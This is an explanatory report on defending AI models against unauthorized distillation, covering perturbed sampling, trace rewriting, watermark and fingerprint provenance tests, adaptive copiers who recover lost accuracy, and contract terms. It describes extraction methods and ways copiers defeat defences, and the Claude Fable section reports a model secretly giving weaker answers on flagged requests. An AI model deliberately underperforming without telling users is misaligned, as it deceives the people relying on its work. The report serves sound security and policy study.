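*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher model picks each token. The method raises the probability of tokens that would harm a student model trained on them, while keeping the text fairly close to what the teacher would otherwise have written.

The provider does not know which student model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It measures the stand-in's loss (its error) on the kind of task it wants to protect, such as maths problems. It then works out which tiny change to the stand-in's parameters would raise that loss fastest, and saves a second copy with that change, which makes it slightly worse at maths.

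At each step of an answer, both copies calculate probabilities for the next token *x*. If the worse copy gives *x* a higher probability than the original does, learning *x* would tend to make a student worse too. The difference gives *x* a harm score:

Δ(*x*) = [log *p*ʷᵒʳˢᵉ(*x*) − log *p*ᵒʳⁱᵍⁱⁿᵃˡ(*x*)] / *ε*

The provider then draws the next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*ᵗᵉᵃᶜʰᵉʳ(*x*)/*τ* + *λ*Δ(*x*))

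Here *ε* is the size of the tiny change, *τ* is the temperature, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. At *λ* = 0 the teacher writes as usual. The harm score is an approximation that takes two runs of a small model per token. Measuring the harm directly would mean training the stand-in on every token in the vocabulary and testing it each time.

Suppose the teacher is about to begin a new line of working and is considering three words. With invented harm scores and *τ* = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

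| Next word | Harm score | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Next" | −0.5 | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| "So" | 0.5 | 25% | 32% | 34% |
| "Fibre" | 2 | 5% | 14% | 31% |

At the middle setting, the teacher still usually starts the line sensibly. At the strongest setting, it writes an irrelevant word almost a third of the time. Each word influences the ones after it, so the rest of the line may go wrong too.

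Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the copier's student. The defence worked even though the student and the stand-in came from different developers. Training on the teacher's answers lowered the student's accuracy while the teacher still solved 70% of the maths problems. Making the teacher's choices more random, without a harm score, lowered the student's accuracy only once the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%.

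Libon and colleagues summarise the original result as a loss of about 40% in the student's accuracy for a loss of about 20% in the teacher's. The undefended teacher solved about 90% of these grade-school problems, so at 70% honest customers would get wrong answers about three times as often.

The text also becomes strange. In one sample at about this strength, the teacher produced a list of unrelated words and a statement that its main role was to provide requests in a format that programs use to call one another, then solved the problem correctly. Customers who see only the final answer might not mind, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already hide the full traces from customers. For those companies, altered traces would be a backup in case copiers obtained the hidden reasoning. The method would be more useful to a provider that wanted to publish its model's full reasoning, if that provider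 could make the altered traces readable.

### Retraining the teacher and rewriting its reasoning

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the teacher by retraining only its last layer. The training aims to keep the teacher's answers correct while pushing its token probabilities away from those of several fixed stand-in students, on the theory that a student finds it hard to learn text it would never have predicted. A mask restricts the second aim to the reasoning tokens, leaving out those of the final answer.

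Once trained, the new layer adds no computation to producing an answer, and the provider can use it in place of the ordinary one. A developer could also put it into a model before releasing the weights, which is impossible with a defence that runs on the provider's computers. Li and colleagues report that the teacher kept or improved its accuracy while students trained on its output did far worse.

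They also offer a theorem that such students will do worse, but it assumes that reasoning that is hard for the stand-ins to learn is also hard for students the provider has never seen. A provider would mostly want to know whether that assumption holds, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, criticise both methods for sometimes producing unnatural text. Their method leaves the teacher model unchanged and has a second language model rewrite its reasoning before the customer sees it. The rewritten version must keep the correct answer and roughly the same meaning. In the simplest form, the researchers instruct the second model to make the reasoning less useful for training. In a more elaborate form, another model proposes many such instructions, and the researchers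 keep those that most reduce the accuracy of stand-in student models.

The best instructions cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed level or often rose. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, perhaps because they were better at learning the faulty reasoning. This is encouraging for providers, since serious copiers start with strong students. But a second model has to rewrite every trace, and Ma and colleagues assumed a copier who learns from a single teacher, whereas the American agencies describe companies that collected answers from several.

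### DistillGuard's comparison

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, March 2026) compared nine versions of simpler defences that a provider could apply to finished answers. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and the student an older Qwen model with 7 billion. Jiang had the teacher answer 10,000 prompts (3,000 in maths, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests), applied each defence to the same answers, and trained a separate student on each altered set.

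Some versions paraphrased the answers, lightly or heavily. Others replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones. The rest removed the reasoning or cut the answers off at a fixed length. The last column of the table shows how much each defence reduced the teacher's own scores, averaged over the three tests, which indicates how much worse the answers become for honest customers.

| Defence | Student: maths (%) | Student: programming (%) | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's average loss (%) |
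|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6 |
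| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4 |

Removing the reasoning from answers was the only change that did a student model much harm, and it did so only in maths. Wrong answers mostly made the student worse at conversation. A student trained on answers of which 30% were wrong solved four more of the 164 programming problems than one trained on unaltered answers, but the difference is probably chance.

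The one success is less convincing than it looks because removing the reasoning also reduced the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Hiding the working after the model has finished it should leave the final answer unchanged, so the procedure probably lost or damaged many of the answers too. That may have harmed the student's training as much as the missing reasoning did. Anthropic's comparison of students trained on full traces and on summaries is probably better evidence of what hiding reasoning achieves.

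The failures Jiang reports are also somewhat uncertain, because the study compares each student's score with the undefended student's instead of measuring how much the student gained from the teacher. If the student had scored 65% in maths before any training, a defence that left it at 65% would have removed the whole benefit of copying. Yet the defence would look useless, because the student would still have 96% of the undefended student's score.

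Jiang's result on paraphrasing seems to contradict that of Ma and colleagues, who also had a model reword the teacher's output. The most likely explanation is that Jiang's paraphraser was instructed only to vary the wording, while the one used by Ma and colleagues was instructed to make the reasoning worse as training material. A provider would therefore gain little by just rewording its answers. Jiang did not test antidistillation sampling, DOGe or the rewriting method of Ma and colleagues, so the study does not show that those fail.

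### When the copier adapts

All these experiments assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the answer. Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against a slightly more capable copier, using the original teacher, stand-in and student and the same 5,231 grade-school maths problems. They examined the defence at five strengths, each of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

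The copier recovered much of the student's lost accuracy by simple processing of the collected answers on its own computers, without extra queries or any need to know how the defence worked. At all five defence settings, the student was now better than before it was trained on the teacher's answers, which made copying worthwhile again. With twice as many queries, the copier recovered nearly all of the loss at the three weakest settings. If the API also allowed prefill, the student gained about five percentage points more, and larger query budgets brought almost full recovery at every setting.

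A provider might reply that it would not let a copier make twice as many queries. Libon and colleagues answer this with what they call the matched-utility budget. A defence that makes answers worse also makes honest customers ask again, so the provider has to allow for those repeats. A copier can then make just as many without standing out. If *a* is the average number of tries an honest customer needs to get a correct answer, a copier with *D* prompts should have a query budget of at least

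*Q* = *a* × *D*

If the teacher is right 70% of the time, independently on each try, *a* is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the copier's budget for 5,231 prompts is about 7,500 queries. The real figure is higher because some problems are hard on every try. A stronger defence raises *a* and so increases the copier's query budget. At the stronger of the five settings, this budget was enough for nearly full recovery.

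The argument depends on customers noticing wrong answers. A programmer whose code fails its tests will ask again, but somebody who asks for a summary of a contract may never find out that it is wrong, so the defence harms them more than the number of extra queries suggests. A copier who wants training material on contracts has the same difficulty recognising good answers, so the defence might also work better there. But most of the campaigns Anthropic reported targeted programming and agents' work, where a copier can often check the results automatically.

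At still higher strengths, asking again no longer helped much, but the teacher was also of little use to anyone. At one such setting, it solved fewer than a third of the problems even with 16 tries at each.

Training after the copying can also weaken the defence. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests antidistillation sampling on students that then go through reinforcement learning. The teacher has 1.5 billion parameters and the student 0.5 billion, so the effect may differ in larger models. But developers of reasoning models commonly use reinforcement learning anyway, so for them it need not be an extra step.

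*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam, Koyejo and Shokri, 2026) models distillation as a minimax game, in which the provider looks for the defence that leaves the copier worst off after the copier's best reply. Suppose a student would reach 60% with unaltered answers. Defence A holds it to 35% if the copier does nothing special, but to only 57% if the copier adapts. Defence B holds it to 48% without adaptation and 50% with it. B is better because nothing stops the copier from adapting, though the usual kind of test would favour A. According to Libon and colleagues, the game's adaptive student learned substantially more than a passive one, which made existing defences look much weaker.

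Li and colleagues also described DOGe as a game, in which the provider moves first and the student responds as well as it can. To make the problem solvable, they trained against fixed stand-ins for the student, which left out the student's response. A fair test of any of these methods would settle the defence first, then let someone who knows about it try to recover the lost accuracy.

Newer methods are meant to make the alterations less obvious. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) trains a small addition to the teacher, with a strength the provider can adjust, and evaluates the reasoning on its fluency as well as the final answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of a trace and treats the chance of being noticed as part of the problem. Subtler changes should be harder for a copier to remove, but also harder for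 an honest customer to notice.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic learned how strongly customers object to hidden changes when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement described classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user.

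Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of the announcement but disclosed it on page 13 of the 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original passage. Anthropic would make Fable less effective, without telling the user, on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with the systems that train them. It might do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

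The hidden safeguard concerned frontier AI development, although some accounts treat it as a measure against distillation. The original passage contrasts it with the "interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts", which users could see. The revised version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), also lists distillation and frontier AI development separately, and Anthropic's apology refers only to frontier AI development. The two measures are easy to confuse because both were partly about competitors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* took the hidden one to be aimed at rivals, especially in China, who might use Claude to build competing models. A rival could do so by having Claude write its training software, without training a student model on Claude's answers.

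Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, arguing that Anthropic would keep its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

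By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. It would now send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and show a notice each time. On the API, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, though developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

Someone attempting distillation also receives answers from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable. This limits what the copier collects, but the answers are still useful for training. Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 95% for Fable.

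### Whether providers may secretly worsen answers

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find out what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could release a hidden one sooner and aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned that honest requests might trigger it more often.

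The same reasoning applies to copying, perhaps more strongly. A copier who gets a notice knows at once that the provider has flagged the request and can try another account, whereas one who gets secretly weakened answers may pay for them, train on them and discover the problem only when the student model performs poorly. A provider could also argue that copiers have broken its terms and so aren't owed its best answers.

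This argument is weaker because providers can't reliably identify copiers, and most of the accounts a detector flags may belong to honest customers. Unlike customers who lose their accounts, those who secretly get weakened answers don't know to appeal. They keep paying, and may build products on code that the provider has deliberately made worse.

Secrecy also stops the provider from learning about its mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that user complaints had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise, and that users cannot complain about a restriction they cannot see. After the change, a reader of that essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

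Altering answers also harms customers the provider has not flagged. Safety researchers told the essay's author that they could not tell whether their work counted as frontier development and were hesitant to use Fable at all. Limiting the changes to a small share of traffic does not help much, because anyone doing similar work still has reason to suspect that their answers have been altered.

Libon and colleagues report another case besides Fable. Leaked source code for Claude Code showed in 2026 that Anthropic's API had been silently adding definitions of invented tools to the instructions in some sessions, to defend against distillation. This may have done honest users little harm, but they had no way to judge whether it did.

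A provider can keep a detector's thresholds secret and still tell customers when it has restricted an answer. If it alters everyone's answers, it can announce that and publish the measured loss of accuracy, so that customers can decide whether the service is still worth the price. The announcement would probably not reduce the protection much, since the simple processing that weakened antidistillation sampling did not depend on knowing about the defence. Secretly giving worse answers to selected customers is much harder to justify, at least while detectors make mistakes and those customers have no way to find out.

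## Proving afterwards that a model was copied

A provider cannot watch someone train a copy of its model, so to enforce a ban on copying, it has to prove that the finished model was copied from its own.

An accusation of copying contains three claims: that the accused company sent the queries, that it trained a model on the answers, and that this training improved the model. Account and network records, like those behind Anthropic's attributions, support only the first claim. Proving the third would require comparing the model with the same model trained without the answers, which usually only the accused company could do.

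### How a provenance signal works

A provenance signal is meant to prove the second claim. The provider adds a faint statistical bias to the teacher's answers and later looks for the same bias in the student.

The usual method relies on a secret key. Before the teacher picks each token, the provider's software combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to label part of the vocabulary, often half of it, "green". It then raises the scores of the green tokens. Suppose the teacher has written "add the two" and is considering four words, two of them green. With invented probabilities, raising the green scores by 1 has this effect:

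| Next word | Green | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "numbers" | no | 40% | 24% |
| "values" | yes | 30% | 48% |
| "figures" | no | 20% | 12% |
| "amounts" | yes | 10% | 16% |

The green words' share rises from 40% to 64%. A reader would not notice, because all four words make sense and the green list changes with the preceding tokens. But a student model trained on many such answers picks up a little of the bias.

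To test a suspect, the provider takes *n* passages that all end in different tokens and measures the average probability *g* that the suspect's next token is green. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green, a model that never learned from the marked answers should average about *γ*. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, calculate an upper limit on the probability of so strong a bias arising by chance, called a p-value:

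*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²)

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the suspect model produces green tokens 53% of the time. Over 1,000 passages, *p* is exp(−1.8), or about 1 in 6, which is too high to establish copying. Over 10,000 passages, it is exp(−18), or about 1 in 66 million. If the suspect model's weights are public, the provider can read the probabilities directly. Otherwise, the provider has to request a token after each passage and count the green ones, which takes more queries for equally strong evidence.

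A p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent, and a provider that tests many innocent models will sometimes get a low p-value by chance. The formula also assumes that the provider chose the key at random, without regard to the suspect model. A provider that tried a million keys on an innocent model could present only the one that fit best, and the resulting p-value would be misleadingly low.

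### From watermarks to fingerprints

Researchers first developed these marks, called watermarks, to recognise text written by AI. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that training on watermarked text can leave detectable traces in the student. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, and trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. When they could inspect the student's weights, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ with 5% of the training text marked, even if the provider did not know which answers the copier had used. When they could only query the student through an API, about 10% had to be marked. If the provider had stored everything it sent the copier, 1% was enough with either kind of access.

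The test can produce false positives because it prompts the student with marked text, and a model that merely repeats phrases from its prompt seems to have inherited the bias. Before Sander and colleagues excluded such repetitions, the API version gave models that had not been trained on marked text an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Afterwards the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They also found that a further round of training raised the p-value for a model that had been trained on marked text from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which would still be strong evidence.

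Xu and colleagues tried to make the mark easier for a student to learn. An ordinary watermark raises all green tokens equally, including words the student would hardly ever use. Their fingerprint adapts antidistillation sampling, and uses a small stand-in model to decide how far to raise or lower each token *x*:

Δ(*x*) = *q*(*x*)(1 − *L*) if *x* is green, and −*q*(*x*)*L* if it is not

Here *q*(*x*) is the stand-in's probability for the token, and *L* is its total probability for all green tokens. If the stand-in assigned the same probabilities as the teacher in the example above, *L* would be 0.4, and the adjustment would be 0.18 for "values" and 0.06 for "amounts". The provider then multiplies both by its chosen strength.

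The researchers trained 100 student models on fingerprinted answers to grade-school maths problems and 100 on unmarked answers. In the hardest setting, the provider could reach the student only through an API, did not know which answers the student had been trained on, and had used a stand-in from a different model family. The fingerprint identified 55 of the 100 copies without a false alarm, compared with 24 for the ordinary watermark. However, 100 models trained on unmarked answers are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate.

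The fingerprint also made the answers worse. The teacher solved 67% of the problems with it, while a similar, unaltered teacher in the antidistillation experiments solved about 90%. Xu and colleagues therefore expect providers to mark only the answers they send to suspected copiers. A copier would then probably train on a mix of marked and unmarked answers, and the signal weakened as the share of marked answers fell.

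A provider that has not marked its answers can try membership inference, which looks for signs that a model was trained on particular texts. Sander and colleagues found that this worked only if the provider knew which texts to test and could inspect the student's probabilities. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the proportion of texts wrongly identified as training data, by comparing the tested texts with others known not to have been used in training. That would make the results more useful in a dispute, but the provider would still need to have kept the answers used to train the student.

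### Innocent ways to acquire a rival's text

A genuine signal shows only that the student learned from marked text. Customers publish a teacher's answers on websites and in shared datasets, and another developer may collect them without using the teacher. Sander and colleagues point out that this can happen even when a developer pays people to write training material, because some of them use ChatGPT. A provider could reduce the doubt by reserving a key for a suspected group of accounts. If a student carried the bias from that key, the marked text it learned from would very probably have come from those accounts.

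A model identifying itself as Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of copying. The web contains many conversations in which those names follow the question "Who are you?", and a model trained on enough of them may reproduce the answer. The absence of a rival's name is also weak evidence against copying, since a copier can remove the name from the training data.

### Lineage tests

A lineage test compares a suspect model's behaviour with the teacher's. The provider does not have to mark anything in advance, so it can test a student trained on answers from years ago. One such test, DuFFin, puts the same multiple-choice questions to both models and calculates how often they choose the same option.

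Similar answers don't prove copying, because good models often agree simply by being right. If two unrelated models each answer 80% of the questions correctly, and independently, they will agree on at least 64%. Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence, but models often make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same web text. Models from one developer are likely to have even more in common. A provider therefore has to show that the suspect model resembles the teacher more than comparable models not trained on the teacher's outputs do.

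### The October 2026 benchmark

Most research on these tests comes from the people who invented them. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a benchmark that compared six extraction methods and ten defences under the same conditions, normally with 1,000 queries. The defences were three query detectors, three ways of making answers less useful for training, three provenance signals and DuFFin.

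The researchers first compared the extraction methods without any defence, using Llama models as teacher and student.

| Method | What the student learns from | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Full answers | 61.10 | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Little more than the solutions | 61.05 | 0.073 |
| SODA | Comparisons of its answers with the teacher's | 61.12 | 0.338 |
| QEDKS | Full answers, partly to follow-up questions | 59.10 | 0.349 |
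| LoRD | The teacher's answers and its own attempts | 57.41 | 0.289 |
| GAD | Feedback from a model that tells the two apart | 55.80 | 0.148 |

The more elaborate methods were no better than plain imitation (SeqKD), which reached 60.7% with only 100 queries. The benchmark does not give the student's score before copying, so it cannot show how much any student gained.

To test the defences, Liu and colleagues switched to Qwen models with 72 and 7 billion parameters and used three of the extraction methods: SeqKD, SODA and QEDKS. Altering the answers had little effect on the students' accuracy. Antidistillation sampling reduced the QEDKS student's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8%, but no other combination of defence and extraction method lowered a student's accuracy by much more than one percentage point, and two students improved slightly. Two of the query detectors flagged every batch of QEDKS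 queries, many of which the method had generated itself, but almost none of the natural-looking SeqKD queries. The false-alarm rates are not very informative because they are based on only four batches of honest traffic.

The benchmark gives p-values for two of the provenance signals, the radioactive watermark and Xu and colleagues' fingerprint. If the signals had survived training, the p-values should be much lower for marked answers than for unmarked ones.

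| Extraction method | Watermark, unmarked | Watermark, marked | Fingerprint, unmarked | Fingerprint, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| QEDKS | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Neither signal distinguished the students trained on marked answers. The third, GINSEW, gave scores of around 10⁻²⁰ or lower both with and without the mark, and these scores are probably numerical noise.

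The QEDKS result is the most worrying for anyone who might be accused of copying, because a student that had never seen a marked answer got a p-value equivalent to 1 in 38 million. Repeated phrases may have caused this, as in Sander and colleagues' early trials, but the benchmark does not show whether they did. The researchers recognised the false alarm because they had trained an unmarked student for comparison. A provider testing a rival's model would have no such student and might well take the result to court.

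The benchmark's setup makes the missing signals less surprising. The benchmark trained its SeqKD student once on 1,000 examples, while Sander and colleagues used 100 times as many and went through them three times. The benchmark also based each green list on the four preceding tokens. In Sander and colleagues' tests, lengthening this window from two tokens to four weakened the signal, raising the average p-value from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.04. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that provenance signals can miss small-scale copying, but little evidence about campaigns with millions of exchanges.

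DuFFin did worse than guessing at telling copies from other models. The SeqKD and SODA students each agreed with the teacher on about 25% of 508 questions, and the QEDKS student on 47%. Four models that had not copied the teacher agreed with it on 28%, 36%, 55% and 70.5%. Across the 12 pairings of a copy with one of these models, the copy scored higher in only 2. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because three of the four were Qwen models like the teacher, and one of those three was the model the students had started from. But two of the three copies also scored below the fourth model, from the French company Mistral.

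Liu and colleagues also had a copier paraphrase or machine-translate the marked answers before training a student on them. Both methods moved the watermark's p-value, which was already too high to prove anything, closer to that of an unmarked student. Across the three signals, paraphrasing reduced the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points and translation by 5 to 11, and both made the student much less faithful to the teacher. The harm probably depends on the quality of the rewriting, because Jiang found that heavy paraphrasing did not harm a student's maths.

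### False accusations

A provider may also accuse a competitor dishonestly. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies tests for stolen image classifiers. In a typical test, the accuser shows a judge a set of images to which its own model gives unusual labels. If the suspect model gives the same labels often enough, the judge concludes that it is a copy.

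Researchers have shown that a dishonest accuser can prepare images that separately trained models also tend to mislabel in the same way. Their false claims against innocent models under six published schemes all succeeded at the threshold they considered most realistic. Amazon's commercial Rekognition service, one of the targets, gave the accuser's labels to about 68% of the images under five of the schemes, where the thresholds for calling it a copy ranged from 3% to 56%. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes, excluding the time to train the accuser's own models. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found that existing fingerprint tests were vulnerable to false claims of this kind.

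Requiring the accuser to register its test with a neutral party before the suspect model exists stops it from tailoring the test to a particular rival, but does not rule out false claims. Most published schemes had not required this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the accuser had registered and timestamped its test, and their false claims still succeeded because the images worked against models the accuser had never seen. They suggest that the judge should either generate the test or try the accuser's test on models the judge has trained independently. If those models also appear to be copies, the test is not evidence of copying.

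Registration would be more useful for a provenance signal, whose p-value depends on a randomly chosen key. The neutral party could generate the key and record when the provider started using it, so the provider couldn't search for a key that gives a low p-value. It could also test models released before that date. These cannot have inherited the signal, so a low p-value for one of them would suggest the kind of error that affected the QEDKS student. Testing them takes much less computation than training new language models for comparison.

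### How an honest developer could clear itself

A falsely accused developer would want to prove that its model did not learn from the provider's answers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers give a trusted verifier their training data, their code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

A model briefly remembers recent training data better than older data, so the verifier can then check whether each saved copy does unusually well on the texts the developer says it had just seen. The verifier can also repeat a few stretches of training to see whether they lead to the next saved copy. To stop a developer from inventing a convenient dataset afterwards, the training order has to come from a hash of the whole dataset, so that changing a single text would scramble the order. In experiments with small language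 models, the checks on memory and order used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Repeating stretches of training takes more.

These checks are better at catching false claims about declared data than at finding undeclared data. The memory check can reveal a secret text only if the verifier knows which text to try. In this experiment, repeating a stretch of training did expose an addition of about 25 million tokens, equal to 5% of the data in that stretch. That is some 8,000 answers of 3,000 tokens each. A copier may need only a few thousand answers, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition confined to a few stretches could go undetected. Their method also excludes reinforcement learning, so it would not cover a copier who used the teacher model to grade a student model's work.

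In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) replace the occasional saved copies with a signed log of every training step. Each entry contains a compact fingerprint of the model before and after the step and a hash of the data used. The system also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. Proofs that rely entirely on cryptography would require less trust, but *ZKPROV* (2025) describes proofs of the training process as generally impractical for large language models. Liu and Sharma instead assume that the developer cannot tamper with the logging software, even though it runs on the developer's own machines.

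Random replays can miss a short burst of forbidden training. The SeqKD student in the October benchmark needed only about 31 steps to go through its 1,000 examples. If a developer disguised 31 such steps in the log and the system replayed a random 1% of all steps, it would have a 73% chance of missing all 31 (0.99³¹). Replaying 10% would reduce this to 4%. It would make sense to replay a much larger share of the steps in the last stages of training, which are usually short and are where a teacher's answers help most.

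Even a perfect log would not show who wrote the training data. A verifier can search the log for a particular answer from the teacher, but will not find that answer if the developer reworded it first. The log also cannot show that a dataset bought as human work came from Claude, or what went into a model that the developer downloaded as a starting point. A verifier could inspect the data for suspicious material, but the developer might be reluctant to show all its data to anyone connected with a competitor.

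A developer also has to start keeping such a log before training begins. A developer without one could use a statistical test such as PRISM, which Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*. The test compares how two models rank the tokens in a dataset by probability. The rankings agree more closely when neither model has trained on the dataset than when one has. In the researchers' experiments, the test reliably ruled out the use of particular datasets. The accused developer would have to give an auditor access to its model's probabilities, and the provider would have to hand over the answers it believes were copied. A favourable result would clear the developer only of training on those answers.

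## Contract terms and whether courts enforce them

A provider that can prove copying still needs a legal claim against the copier. The most obvious one is breach of contract, because customers accept terms that forbid most of what copiers do. But American courts may refuse to enforce some of those terms, and a provider that wins on the others could recover very little.

### What the terms forbid

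The main providers all forbid customers from using their services to build rival models, but they define a rival differently. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 forbids using its models' answers to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It allows customers to fine-tune models through OpenAI's services, and to train models that mainly sort or classify data as long as they keep those models to themselves. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, dated 17 June 2025, are broader and forbid using Claude to build any competing product or service. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, dated 23 March 2026, forbid developing models that compete with the Gemini API. They also forbid attempts to extract or replicate any part of the service, including the model's weights.

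Microsoft had the widest ban of the four, according to a survey of terms by the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). In July 2024 its services agreement forbade using its AI services, or data from them, to improve "any other AI service", even one that did not compete with Microsoft's. Meta's licence for Llama 2 had banned using the model's output to improve other language models, but its licence for Llama 3.1 dropped the ban and required developers to start the names of derived models with "Llama".

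OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on damages than on what they forbid:

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Banned, including "model extraction or stealing attacks" | Banned, along with duplicating the service |
| Reselling | No reselling or leasing of accounts, no trade in API keys | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Account details | Must be accurate and current | Customer must help Anthropic verify identity and use |
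| Owner of the answers | Customer | Customer |
| Disputes | Arbitration, in San Francisco if in person | Arbitration in San Francisco, or Dublin for European customers |
| Court orders to stop abuse | Available | Available |
| Lost profits | Recoverable if the customer breaks the main restrictions | Excluded |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |

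ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found Anthropic's terms unchanged in October 2026. OpenAI's newer terms, dated 1 January 2026, still give customers ownership of the answers, according to ConductAtlas.

Neither company needs a court's permission to suspend an account. Anthropic can do so if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken the restrictions. Henderson and Lemley found that, up to December 2024, model developers had enforced their terms only by suspending accounts. None had sought damages or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), although many people had trained models on ChatGPT's answers and published the results. Stanford researchers, for example, trained a small model called Alpaca this way.

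### Access terms and output terms

An access term governs how a customer obtains answers, and an output term governs what the customer does with them. If a company opens one account under its real name, pays the full price and trains a rival model on the answers, it has broken only an output term. A shop that opens 50 accounts under invented names to get free trial credit for its customer-service chatbot has broken only access terms. The campaigns that Anthropic reported would have broken both kinds of term.

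A term's wording can blur the distinction between restricting output and restricting use of the service. OpenAI forbids using output to develop competing models, which is a restriction on output. Anthropic forbids accessing Claude in order to build a competitor, so the breach happens when the customer sends the queries. That might help Anthropic argue that its ban concerns the use of its service and not the copying of text, though a judge may well disregard the phrasing. Anthropic's wording also fails to cover a customer who collected answers for an honest purpose and decided a year later to train a competing model on them, because that customer did not access Claude in order to compete.

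### Who agreed to the terms

A contract claim fails if the defendant never agreed to the contract. American courts readily enforce terms that a customer clicked to accept, and are more sceptical of terms shown only through a link the customer had no reason to open. Anthropic's terms take effect when the customer consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. A customer who clicked to accept will struggle to deny agreeing, so proving agreement is rarely a serious obstacle when the copier has its own account.

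False names make it harder to establish who agreed to the contract. Using one does not free a person from the contract, but the provider wants to sue the employer, so it must show that the person was acting on the employer's behalf. Request metadata of the kind Anthropic used to identify particular researchers would be important evidence. The employer could reply that its staff acted without permission, but that argument would persuade few judges if the company then trained a model on the data they had collected.

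Proxy networks are a bigger problem because of privity, the rule that a contract binds only its parties. The network's operator accepted the provider's terms, but the developer who bought the answers may never have seen them. Henderson and Lemley write that the terms do not "run with" the output. If a user posts a thousand of Claude's answers online, a competitor can train on them without having agreed to the terms.

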